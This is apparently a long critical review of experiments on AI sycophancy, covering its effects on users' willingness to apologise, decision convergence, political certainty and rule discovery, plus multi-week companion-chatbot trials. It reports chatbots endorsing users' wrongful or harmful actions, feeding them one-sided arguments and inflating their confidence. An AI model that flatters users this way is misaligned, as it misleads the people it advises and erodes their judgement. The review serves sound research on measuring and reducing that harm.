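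### Sampling error and the power statement

The preprint contains a mistake about statistical power. Cheng and colleagues write that they aimed to recruit 800 people for the live chat to detect an effect of d ≥ 0.1. By the formula given earlier, two groups of 400 have 80% power to detect an effect of at least about 0.2, but only about 29% power to detect an effect of 0.1.

The most likely explanation is a mislabelled statistic. Some power calculations use Cohen's f, which is half of d when there are two equal groups, and detecting an f of 0.1 takes almost exactly 800 people. The main text of the *Science* article does not repeat the claim, and the full methods are in a supplement, so the criticism applies to the preprint.

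It makes almost no difference to the main results. In the live chat, the effect on willingness to repair is 3.6 standard errors from zero, and the effect on belief is about 9. Even if the true effect on repair were only 0.2, significant results from a study this size would overstate it by about 12% on average. The researchers also preregistered all three experiments, corrected for testing several outcomes, and posted their data, code and materials. Very few of the HCI papers covered earlier did all of that.

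Low power matters more for the results that were not significant. Cheng and colleagues found no significant sign that the tone of a reply changed the effect of sycophancy on either outcome, and they conclude that changes of style are unlikely to work as a remedy. The Decoder reported that attempts to counteract the effect "failed entirely". But the estimated loss of willingness to repair was 1.34 points with machine-like replies and 1.55 with warm ones, and the interval for that difference runs from 0.65 points in favour of the machine-like tone to 0.22 against it. A plainer tone might do nothing, or it might remove about a third of the loss, but it is very unlikely to remove most of it.

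### A comparison with a chatbot that always disapproves

The non-sycophantic chatbot in the live study had instructions to treat the user as being in the wrong, whatever the user had done. The experiment therefore compared a chatbot that always approves with one that always disapproves, and it cannot show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

The data don't show how much of the difference between the two groups the sycophantic chatbot caused. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated their own rightness at 5.1, the sycophantic chatbot changed nothing and the disapproving one lowered the rating by a full point. If they would have rated it at 4.1, the sycophantic chatbot caused the whole difference. A rating in between would mean that both chatbots contributed. The paper's title says that sycophantic AI "decreases" prosocial intentions, but the experiment shows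 only that those intentions were lower than with a disapproving AI.

Cheng and colleagues list the missing neutral condition among their limitations. They left it out because participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. That is a real difficulty, but it is also a reason to test such replies, because a company that removes flattery will achieve very little if neutral replies have the same effect. The difficulty does not apply to a group that has no chat, or to collecting ratings before the conversation as well as after it, although asking beforehand would have given participants a stronger hint about the study's purpose.

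The sycophantic half of the comparison is more realistic. The researchers fed the conversations from the live study to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without special instructions, and these models endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the sycophantic chatbot. From the second exchange on, the side the experimental chatbot had already taken may have influenced the models' replies. Still, the check suggests that the sycophantic chatbot did not greatly exaggerate the behavior of chatbots on the market in 2025.

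The experiment is therefore best read as a comparison between the products of 2025 and a chatbot that finds fault with everyone. No company would sell such a chatbot, so a company that retrained its model would probably end up somewhere between the two, with a smaller benefit. If the retrained model were halfway between them and the effect shrank in proportion, willingness to repair would rise by about a quarter of a point, or d = 0.13. A study would need more than 900 people per group to detect that reliably.

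It is also unclear whether the higher confidence in the live chat was a mistake. In the vignettes, the top-voted Reddit comment at least provides an outside judgment that the person in the story was wrong. Nobody judged the real conflicts in the live chat, and the researchers had chosen types of dispute in which both sides could have a reasonable case. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. A chatbot that persuades these people that they acted immorally and owe someone an apology also does harm, but in this experiment their greater willingness to apologise would count as a benefit of avoiding sycophancy.

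In an exploratory analysis of the live chat, fewer than 10% of the sycophantic chatbot's messages considered the other person's point of view, while the disapproving chatbot did so much more often. Cheng and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work by narrowing people's attention to themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the verdict, because the chatbot that mentioned the other person more often also blamed the user. A third chatbot that raised the other person's side without passing judgement would have been a better comparison. It would have tested the explanation and been much closer to something a company might actually release.

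### Choosing stories that the model got wrong

The four vignettes also do not show the effect of average AI advice. The researchers picked them because GPT-4o had disagreed with the top-voted comment, so they show only what happens when the model approves of someone the forum blamed. Many people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel have done nothing wrong, and a supportive answer to them may be correct.

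The choice is reasonable for a study of how sycophancy does harm, because such a study needs examples of sycophancy. But estimating the total harm to users requires multiplying the size of the effect by how often the situation arises, and the experiments measure only the size of the effect.

There were also only four stories. The confidence intervals in the table show how much the results might vary with a different sample of people, but not with a different sample of stories. The effect persisted when the researchers adjusted for which story people had read, which is reassuring. But four is still a small number from which to generalise to family quarrels, and recruiting ten times as many participants would not help. The live chat is much stronger in this respect because each of its 800 participants brought their own conflict.

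### Ratings, letters and demand

The score for willingness to repair comes from statements such as "I should apologize for what happened". These measure what people think they ought to do, which differs slightly from what they intend to do and more from what they will do. The live chat also concerned a past conflict, so some participants may have apologised years before.

Participants gave their ratings once, straight after the conversation. The researchers then told them that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned and was not a real judgement. This was ethical, but it would have interfered with any attempt to measure whether the effect lasted. The effect might have faded by the evening or grown with repeated use. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI at Pennsylvania State University, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with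 a model, so a single session could understate the problem. Other researchers have followed chatbot users for up to three weeks.

The word "dependence" in the paper's title refers mainly to how likely participants said they were to use the same adviser again for similar problems, which is less than the word suggests. In the live chat, people with the sycophantic chatbot scored 0.61 points higher on this question than people with the other chatbot. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. But the other chatbot had treated participants' conduct as immoral for a whole conversation. A preference for the friendlier one is unsurprising and does not establish that people prefer flattery to balanced advice, and not every experiment finds that they do.

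The best evidence of a change in behaviour comes from the messages participants wrote to the other person in the story. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of writers in the non-sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic one. This difference is easy to understand and deserves more attention than the percentage changes in average ratings.

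Two details of the task weaken it somewhat. The recipients were characters in a story, so the writer gave up nothing by apologising. The instructions, according to the preprint, also asked people to explain "why you are in the right or in the wrong". Participants had just read a reply that answered this question and argued for its answer, and many may have repeated it as in a comprehension exercise.

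Demand effects are a concern for the vignette ratings for the same reason. A participant who reads "You're not in the wrong" and then rates how right they were, as if they were the person addressed, may just repeat the opinion in the reply. This problem should have been smaller in the live chat because people talked about themselves, met only one chatbot each, and took part online.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's results give a rough idea of how much demand could matter. If the live-chat participants reacted to hints as strongly as people in those experiments reacted to weak cues, demand could account for about half of the effect on repair (0.13 of d = 0.26). If they reacted as strongly as people did to an explicit request for a favour, demand could account for all of the effect on repair and nearly all of the effect on belief. Nothing in the live chat resembled such a request, so the smaller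 correction is more likely.

In the second vignette study, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Cheng and colleagues treat this as evidence that an appearance of neutrality makes sycophancy more dangerous, but they did not randomly assign people to see the adviser as objective; they asked about it after people had read the reply. People who found the reply convincing would tend both to adopt its verdict and to call it objective, which would produce the same pattern. In the live study, participants' written comments mentioned objectivity about equally often for the sycophantic chatbot (7%) and the other one (8%).

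### What "49% more often" means

The paper's most repeated number comes from a test of 11 AI models, not from the later experiments on people. The researchers measured how often the models endorsed what users had done, and reported that the models did so "49% more often than humans". Fortune (2026) repeated the figure, as did an expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users' misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*. Scientific American wrote that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view.

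The 49% figure is a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The rates for individual models in Cheng and colleagues' preprint range from 77% to 94% and average about 87%, which is 48 points above the human rate. If the models had endorsed users 49% more often than humans did, their rate would have been 58%. They endorsed users more than twice as often, so the usual wording, "49% more often", understates the result.

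The figure of 49 seems to be an average over three sets of questions. The gap was 48 points for the requests for advice. On 2,000 posts where the Reddit forum had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dubious actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. The human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. A fresh group of human readers would surely have sided with some of the posters, though probably not half.

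The 39% and 87% figures also leave out most of the answers. The researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, because human raters often disagreed about the vaguer ones. This excluded 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. As a share of all answers, calculated from the preprint's counts, humans explicitly endorsed the action about 12% of the time and the models about 25%. The models still did so about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 48 points to 13, and two of the eleven models endorsed the action no more often than humans did. The preprint includes this alternative measure as a check, and it would have been helpful to include it in the headlines.

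The tests ran between March and August 2025 on models released in 2024 and 2025, so these rates can't be used to estimate the rates for chatbots people use at the end of 2026. The experiments on people remain more relevant, because a flattering reply should affect its reader in much the same way whichever model wrote it.

### Meng's letter and the right human baseline

In July 2026 *Science* printed *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link between how developers train a model and what its users then do. Meng's main criticism is of the human advice the researchers compared with the models' advice, which was mostly top-voted Reddit comments, with a few answers from professional columnists. Meng objects that such answers may not reflect real social life, where "humans are also likely to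 behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

This point about the 49-point gap is fair. A stranger on Reddit risks nothing by being blunt, and other readers may upvote blunt replies. Most of us ask friends and relatives about a quarrel, and they often take our side. If a chatbot flatters no more than a friend would, someone who asks it instead of the friend may be no worse off.

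*Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers' reply, argues that the right baseline depends on the role people expect an AI to play. Users treat the same system as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, so "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point". The researchers chose people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often regard AI as neutral and objective. They add that the result also held against the judgements of paid online workers. They consider it an open question whether friends and family would agree with the advice-seeker more or less than strangers do.

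Both sides have a point, and the dispute can't be settled without data on what friends actually say. But it concerns only the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people. The three experiments compared one AI reply with another, so their results don't depend on how sycophantic friends are. For a company deciding how to train its model, the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison matters more than the lack of data on friends.

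Meng also warned, in another passage that Simanaitis quotes, that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic and less useful. The researchers replied that their first vignette study had separated sycophancy from warmth, and that warmth did not account for the effects. Their reply answers the suggestion that a friendly tone was responsible, but it only partly answers the worry about usefulness, because participants in all three experiments rated the disapproving replies as worse. Nobody tested how people would rate a warm reply that disagreed only where it should.

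### The policy recommendations

Cheng and colleagues draw firm conclusions for policy. They argue that market forces are unlikely to solve the problem, because users like sycophantic answers and developers train models on what users like. They call for accountability rules that recognise sycophancy as "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm", and say regulators could require companies to audit a model's behaviour before release, using measures such as the endorsement rate. They also say developers should train models for people's long-term good as well as their immediate satisfaction, and that warnings or lessons about AI flattery could help users.

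In its announcement, Stanford (2026), where most of the team works, called sycophancy an urgent safety issue that needs attention from developers and policymakers. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a clinical review, describes the paper as "pivotal" and as direct support for treating sycophancy as a psychosocial safety concern.

The evidence is good enough to justify measuring sycophancy before release, because measuring it is fairly cheap and the case for doing so does not depend on the exact size of the harm. The evidence for a legal limit is weaker, because the experiments tested only the two extremes and so cannot show how much approval is too much. The evidence for warnings is weaker still. In the second vignette study, telling people that an AI had written the reply did not detectably protect them, though a warning specifically about flattery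 might work better.

An audit based on the endorsement rate would also need to include an equal number of cases in which the user behaved well, and penalise the model for blaming those users. The paper does not propose this safeguard. The Reddit test contains only posts in which the forum judged the poster to be in the wrong, and most of the other statements describe something harmful. A model could therefore get a perfect score on both by condemning everybody, as the disapproving chatbot in the live study did. The forum has plenty of cases in which the poster behaved well. The preprint mentions a balanced set of 4,000 posts, of which the published test used the 2,000 that were judged against the poster.

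## Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a comparison group that decided without an AI adviser, which Cheng and colleagues' study lacked, and reached a much less worrying conclusion. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans online in March 2026, and each made ten decisions, some after talking to a chatbot and some without. The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the user was already inclined to do. Yet people with opposite inclinations ended up closer together after talking to it than people who hadn't talked to a chatbot.

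### The tasks and the three conditions

Enke and colleagues had assembled the thirty decision tasks for an earlier project, mostly from suggestions by leading behavioural and experimental economists. The tasks include splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Because Conlon and Schwardmann used a ready-made set, they could not pick tasks where flattery was especially likely or unlikely to do harm.

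In one task, participants decide how many counting jobs to take on, up to 20. Each job pays 25 cents and involves counting the 1s in a table of 64 numbers.

1. Participants read the description and answered two questions to show that they understood it.
2. They clicked a button to say whether they were leaning towards more jobs or fewer.
3. A random draw gave them no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, and opened with a prewritten message that stated the person's leaning.
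4. They chose a number of jobs from 0 to 20.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one had a single extra instruction, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". Everyone did at least three tasks in each condition.

In one published conversation, a participant leaning towards more jobs asked the ordinary chatbot how long the jobs would take. It worked out that doing all 20 would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5, and warned that they could get tedious. The participant settled on 10. Another participant, who was leaning towards fewer jobs, talked to the more sycophantic chatbot. It called this sensible and praised the participant's reasoning, and the participant chose 4.

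The researchers checked how sycophantic the chatbots were by listing 201 arguments for and against the options and having another AI model mark which ones came up in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot supported the user's leaning with 62% of the arguments it raised, and the more sycophantic chatbot did so with 77%. Human raters agreed with the AI model's markings 79% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

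### Measuring divergence

Divergence is the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. Suppose that, without a chat, people leaning towards more counting jobs choose 14 on average and people leaning towards fewer choose 6, a gap of 8 jobs. If the averages after a chat are 13 and 7, the gap is 6, so choices have converged by 2 jobs. Dividing these gaps by the standard deviation of choices in the no-chat group puts all thirty tasks on one scale.

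On that scale, the gap without a chat was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103:

change in divergence = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.28 standard deviations.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.03, which is not significantly different from no change (p = 0.34). The interval runs from a gap about 0.10 smaller to one 0.04 larger, so any average divergence in these tasks was very small. This makes the null result much more informative than those of the small studies described earlier.

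However, the extra sycophancy left opposed groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did (p < 0.001). Flattery did affect participants, but the information that came with it apparently made up for the effect.

### How solid the convergence is

About a third of the convergence depends on three tasks with only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Anything that makes people choose more haphazardly in such a task brings the groups closer together, because someone who leans towards cooperating can only switch to not cooperating. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those three tasks with ratings of how certain people were, the convergence fell from 0.21 to 0.13 (interval 0.06 to 0.21). The lower figure is still clearly above zero, and it is probably a better one to remember than 0.22.

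The results for single tasks are much less certain. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only 10 met even the lenient 10% threshold. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed divergence at that threshold. Each task had only about 170 decisions per condition, so a comparison within one task could reliably detect only changes of roughly half a standard deviation or more.

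This matters most for the eight tasks with a moral or social side, which are the most like a personal quarrel. On these tasks, the ordinary chatbot brought people 0.07 closer (interval from 0.21 closer to 0.07 further apart), while the more sycophantic chatbot moved them 0.08 apart (interval from 0.07 closer to 0.22 further apart). The researchers found no significant difference between moral tasks and the rest, but the data on moral tasks alone can't rule out modest harm from a very sycophantic chatbot.

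The results for confidence also differed from those for choices. After each decision with more than two options, participants said how sure they were that the best answer lay on their side of a dividing line, such as above or below $1.50 in the task about sharing money. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot pushed the confidence of opposed groups apart by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.04 to 0.19), while the ordinary chatbot did not push them apart. This result appears only in an appendix table, but it is the closest to what Cheng and colleagues measured, and the effect is in the same direction.

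The paper concludes that current AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". The evidence for improvement comes from the seven tasks with a correct answer, where the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.22). In the other 23 tasks, convergence is not obviously good. For example, if a generous person gives less to a stranger after a chat and a stingy person gives more, nobody can say that either has judged better.

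### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also described the experiment to 249 researchers and asked them to predict the result. They reached these researchers through mailing lists in experimental economics, decision-making and human-computer interaction. Of the researchers, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices apart, and only 10.0% expected convergence as large as the experiment produced.

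The survey may exaggerate how wrong the experts were. They read a definition of sycophancy and answered a question about it just before making their prediction, which probably had them thinking about flattery, as the researchers acknowledge. The experts were also right that sycophancy pushes towards divergence, but they underestimated how much useful content would come with it. Still, the survey is a warning against judging a chatbot's effect on people from transcripts alone, since 84.7% of the experts correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic.

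### Discounting the flattery

Why would advice that leans towards the user pull users away from their own leanings? Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Their model comes down to one formula:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Here w is the weight people give to the advice, and the slant is how far the chatbot shifts its answer towards the user.

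Suppose two people make estimates of 60 and 40, and the chatbot's honest estimate is 50. It slants its answer by 4 towards each person's estimate, so they hear 54 and 46. Both expect this and correct the advice to 50. If each then averages the corrected advice with their own estimate, they end at 55 and 45, which halves the gap between them. If the slant is 14 but they still expect 4, they hear 64 and 36, correct these to 60 and 40, and don't move. This resembles what happened with the more sycophantic chatbot. If they expect no slant and get one of 4, they end at 57 and 43, so they still converge, but by less than when they corrected for it.

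There is fairly good evidence that information causes the convergence. Besides the drop in errors, choices converged more in conversations where the ordinary chatbot raised more opposing arguments or stated more facts. Choices did not converge more in longer chats, which counts against the idea that people just needed time to think. These are correlations, though, and what a chatbot says depends partly on what the user says to it.

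The evidence that participants discounted the chatbot's flattery is weaker, because nobody asked them how much flattery they expected. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest (p = 0.02). We would expect this difference if regular users had learned to correct for flattery.

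But regular users also found the conversations more useful, so they may give AI advice more weight. The results for the more sycophantic chatbot fit that explanation slightly better. If occasional users were failing to discount flattery, they should also have converged less than regular users with that chatbot, yet the gap narrowed by about 0.03 in both groups. The estimates are too imprecise to show which explanation is right.

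### Short chats about small sums

Most of the tasks involved a few dollars, and participants had formed their leaning moments before the chat. A preference for 15 counting jobs over 10 is easy to give up, but someone who has spent a week angry at a sister has a stake in being right. In the economic tasks, the chatbot could also supply facts that the user lacked, such as the likely return on shares. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, and the other person has most of the missing facts. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved.

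The chats were also brief, with replies of about two sentences, and participants earned a bonus for staying engaged and on topic. Longer replies would probably not have changed the slant much, because when the researchers removed the instruction to be brief, the first replies doubled in length but favoured the user about as often. They could not use this test to find out what happens over an hour or a month.

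The experiment did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Comparing an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot measures the net effect of everything the chatbot does, including supplying facts and arithmetic. A company deciding whether to reduce flattery needs to know whether the same facts would help more without it. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% reduced convergence by 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, lowering the share from 62% to 50% would increase convergence by about 0.14. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows that less sycophantic advice could be better even if ordinary AI advice did no harm here.

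### Two studies of beliefs

Politics is closer to the cases tied to people's identity that the thirty tasks leave out. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their views, or one told to question them, while a fourth group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude and certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

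The validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning one made them less extreme and less certain. People who had talked to the validating chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, the ordinary chatbot had no detectable effect on political attitudes. So in politics too, the harm came from a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. However, with about 270 people per group, a comparison of final ratings could reliably detect only differences of at least about d = 0.24, so a small effect of the ordinary chatbot remains possible.

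In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation. One-sided facts caused the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation made the chatbot more enjoyable. This agrees with the thirty-task experiment, in which the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. Removing the compliments but leaving the one-sided arguments could therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it much safer.

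They found that participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This fits badly with the discounting account, because people who think an adviser is unbiased have no reason to correct for its slant.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) assume that users do not correct for a chatbot's sycophancy. Suppose you see the numbers 2-4-6 and guess that the rule is "increases by 2", when the real rule is "all even numbers". If a chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both rules, so it gives you no reason to prefer either. But if you take it for a random example of the real rule, you become more confident in your guess. The researchers prove that, averaged over many such users, beliefs get no closer to the truth, although each user becomes surer of their first guess.

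In the experiment, 557 people saw three sequences in turn. After each one, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Everyone's first sequence was 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the other two.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
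| No instruction (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to praise participants but not how to choose examples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. That is no worse than with the default chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples hurt performance more than praise did.

Confirming and contradicting examples produced a large, clear difference in confidence of about 30 points (d = 1.04). The effect on finding the rule depends on the comparison. Participants with the default chatbot found the rule less often than those with the random list, by 24 percentage points (interval 13 to 34). The preregistered comparisons with contradicting examples gave smaller differences. The confirming chatbot was 6 points behind, which was not significant (p = 0.14), and the default chatbot was 8 points behind, which was just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043).

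Batista and Griffiths also report that participants found the rule at statistically equivalent rates with the default and confirming chatbots. But they counted any difference below 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That threshold is twice the success rate with the default chatbot, so the claim means little.

Dropout was also uneven, with 16% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. This can't explain the main gap in discovery, because even if a sixth of the random group had left and everyone who left would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule.

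The task took about five minutes and had no condition without a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have done better alone. The random list is also an odd alternative to a chatbot, though it is a useful benchmark for the effect of unbiased evidence. Most people know that an adviser may be trying to be nice, but participants probably had little reason to suspect that the examples were chosen to suit them, which may be why they seem not to have discounted the evidence.

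### The same question with different comparisons

The table sets these results beside Cheng and colleagues' live chat. SD stands for standard deviation.

| Experiment and task | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann, 30 decisions | Ordinary chatbot and no chat | Gap between opposed choices | 0.22 SD smaller |
| Same | More sycophantic chatbot and no chat | Gap between opposed choices | No clear change |
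| Same | More sycophantic and ordinary chatbot | Gap between opposed choices | 0.18 SD larger |
| Same | More sycophantic chatbot and no chat | Gap in confidence | 0.12 SD larger |
| Rathje and colleagues, politics | Sycophantic and disagreeable chatbot | Extremity and certainty | Higher |
| Batista and Griffiths, hidden rule | Default chatbot and random examples | Finding the rule | 24 points lower |
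| Cheng and colleagues, own quarrels | Sycophantic and disapproving chatbot | Belief in being right | 1.03 points higher (scale of 1 to 7) |

The first three rows come from one experiment, with the same participants and outcome. Someone could use them to report accurately that AI advice brings people together, that very sycophantic advice has no effect, or that sycophancy drives people apart. In the rest of the table, sycophancy raises certainty fairly consistently, but its effect on what people choose or discover depends much more on what it is compared with.

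### Do users want more flattery?

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic adviser, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found a slight preference for the ordinary chatbot. Their participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference is only marginally significant. A gap of 0.07 would result if one person in fifteen gave a rating one point lower. This is poor evidence that users dislike flattery, though it is good evidence that they don't strongly want more of it.

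The most likely reason for the conflict is that the two teams compared different things. Cheng and colleagues used a chatbot that took the other side as their alternative, while Conlon and Schwardmann used an ordinary one, which was already agreeable. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) made both kinds of comparison in one experiment. In it, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with an ordinary chatbot, one of two sycophantic versions, or an "objective" one instructed to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful. On five-point scales, people rated the objective chatbot 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

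With about 50 people per group, the smaller study could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery, but the much larger thirty-task experiment did not find one either. The results suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from critical to ordinarily agreeable, and then levels off.

The topic may also matter. People deciding how many jobs to take on want help with the decision, and empty encouragement wastes their few minutes, whereas people describing a quarrel may want support. The designs differed too. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could compare several chatbots, while Cheng and colleagues' live-chat participants used only one. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people rated the objective chatbot lower because it disagreed or because of its tone when disagreeing.

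If approval does level off, companies have little commercial reason to make chatbots more sycophantic than they are. A market comparison in the thirty-task experiment is consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading ones as of September 2026. On average, all of them favoured what the user was leaning towards, but none as much as the more sycophantic chatbot, and there has been no clear trend since 2024. These were single replies about economic tasks, so they show little about long personal conversations. Levelling-off would also give companies a reason not to reduce sycophancy, because a chatbot that disagrees more often may lose approval even when it is right.

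## Trials that followed chatbot users for weeks

The conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's study lasted at most four minutes, and Cheng and colleagues measured people's reactions immediately after the chat. Neither team could find out whether people come to depend on a chatbot, either wanting it more and more or finding it hard to do without. They also couldn't tell whether reactions fade as the experience becomes familiar (habituation) or whether any harm lasts. Researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly to detect these changes.

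Following chatbot users for weeks is expensive. One four-week trial paid each participant $100 for finishing, and more than half of the people who enrolled are missing from its results. Several large trials have nevertheless followed people for three or four weeks, and their findings differ from those of one-session studies in some important ways.

### Warm and cold chatbots over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that try to befriend the user. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The team asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,996 had at least one conversation.

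The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of their own. To make the five versions, the researchers added or subtracted a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. This let them control the warmth precisely, and users couldn't easily change it by talking to the model. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British policy, with a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't.

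After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. Developers who tested only first conversations would have overestimated the later gap nearly threefold.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people who talked to warm chatbots scored 6 points higher on a question about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over, and 10 points higher on feeling understood. At the end, they also scored about 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on that measure a month later.

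The evidence that attachment grew is weaker. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, slightly faster with warmer chatbots (p = 0.045). But most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, which changed what the question measured. As a check on self-reports, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Overall, 44% of participants did so, with no significant difference on average between warm and cold versions.

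They also sorted people by their individual trends and found that 23% liked the chatbot less over time but felt sadder to stop, which they describe as signals of dependency. That is lower than the 28% we would expect if the two trends were unrelated, given that the published shares imply about 41% of people liked the chatbot less over time and 68% felt sadder to stop. The comparison between groups is more useful, and implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one (p = 0.025, one-sided).

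Compared with cold chatbots, warm ones changed users' emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and their social health by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These results are reassuring in that the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average differences in well-being. But everyone in it used a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of daily chats, warm or cold, was better or worse than none.

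Kirk and colleagues tried to fill this gap using the people who had talked to the chatbot only once. But they had not randomly assigned people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start. This part of the paper also probably contains a misprint. It reports that a month of political conversations improved emotional health by 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, which is oddly lopsided.

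### ChatGPT, loneliness and the people who used it most

The trial that paid $100 tested ChatGPT itself. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and analysed 981 of them. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion report, describe the design. The researchers combined three ways of talking with three kinds of task, which made nine groups of about 109 people:

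- text, a voice with a neutral and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging one;
- daily prompts on personal subjects, daily prompts on practical subjects such as budgeting, or no set subject.

The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use" (signs of compulsive or unhealthy use). Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. With about 327 people for each way of talking, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.22, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. So a large average effect of voice or topic is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

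The companion report seems to contradict this. It lists several significant differences, including less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text. But these differences appear after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, which may have depended on the chatbot they were assigned. The adjusted comparison therefore loses the main benefit of random assignment. Suppose the engaging voice leads cheerful people to chat for an hour a day, while only the loneliest people chat that long by text. Among people with equal usage, the voice users will then look less lonely even if the voice had no effect on their loneliness.

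The finding that attracted most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and reported more dependence and problematic use. However, the researchers had not assigned anyone to use it more. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, and a small group chose to use it far more.

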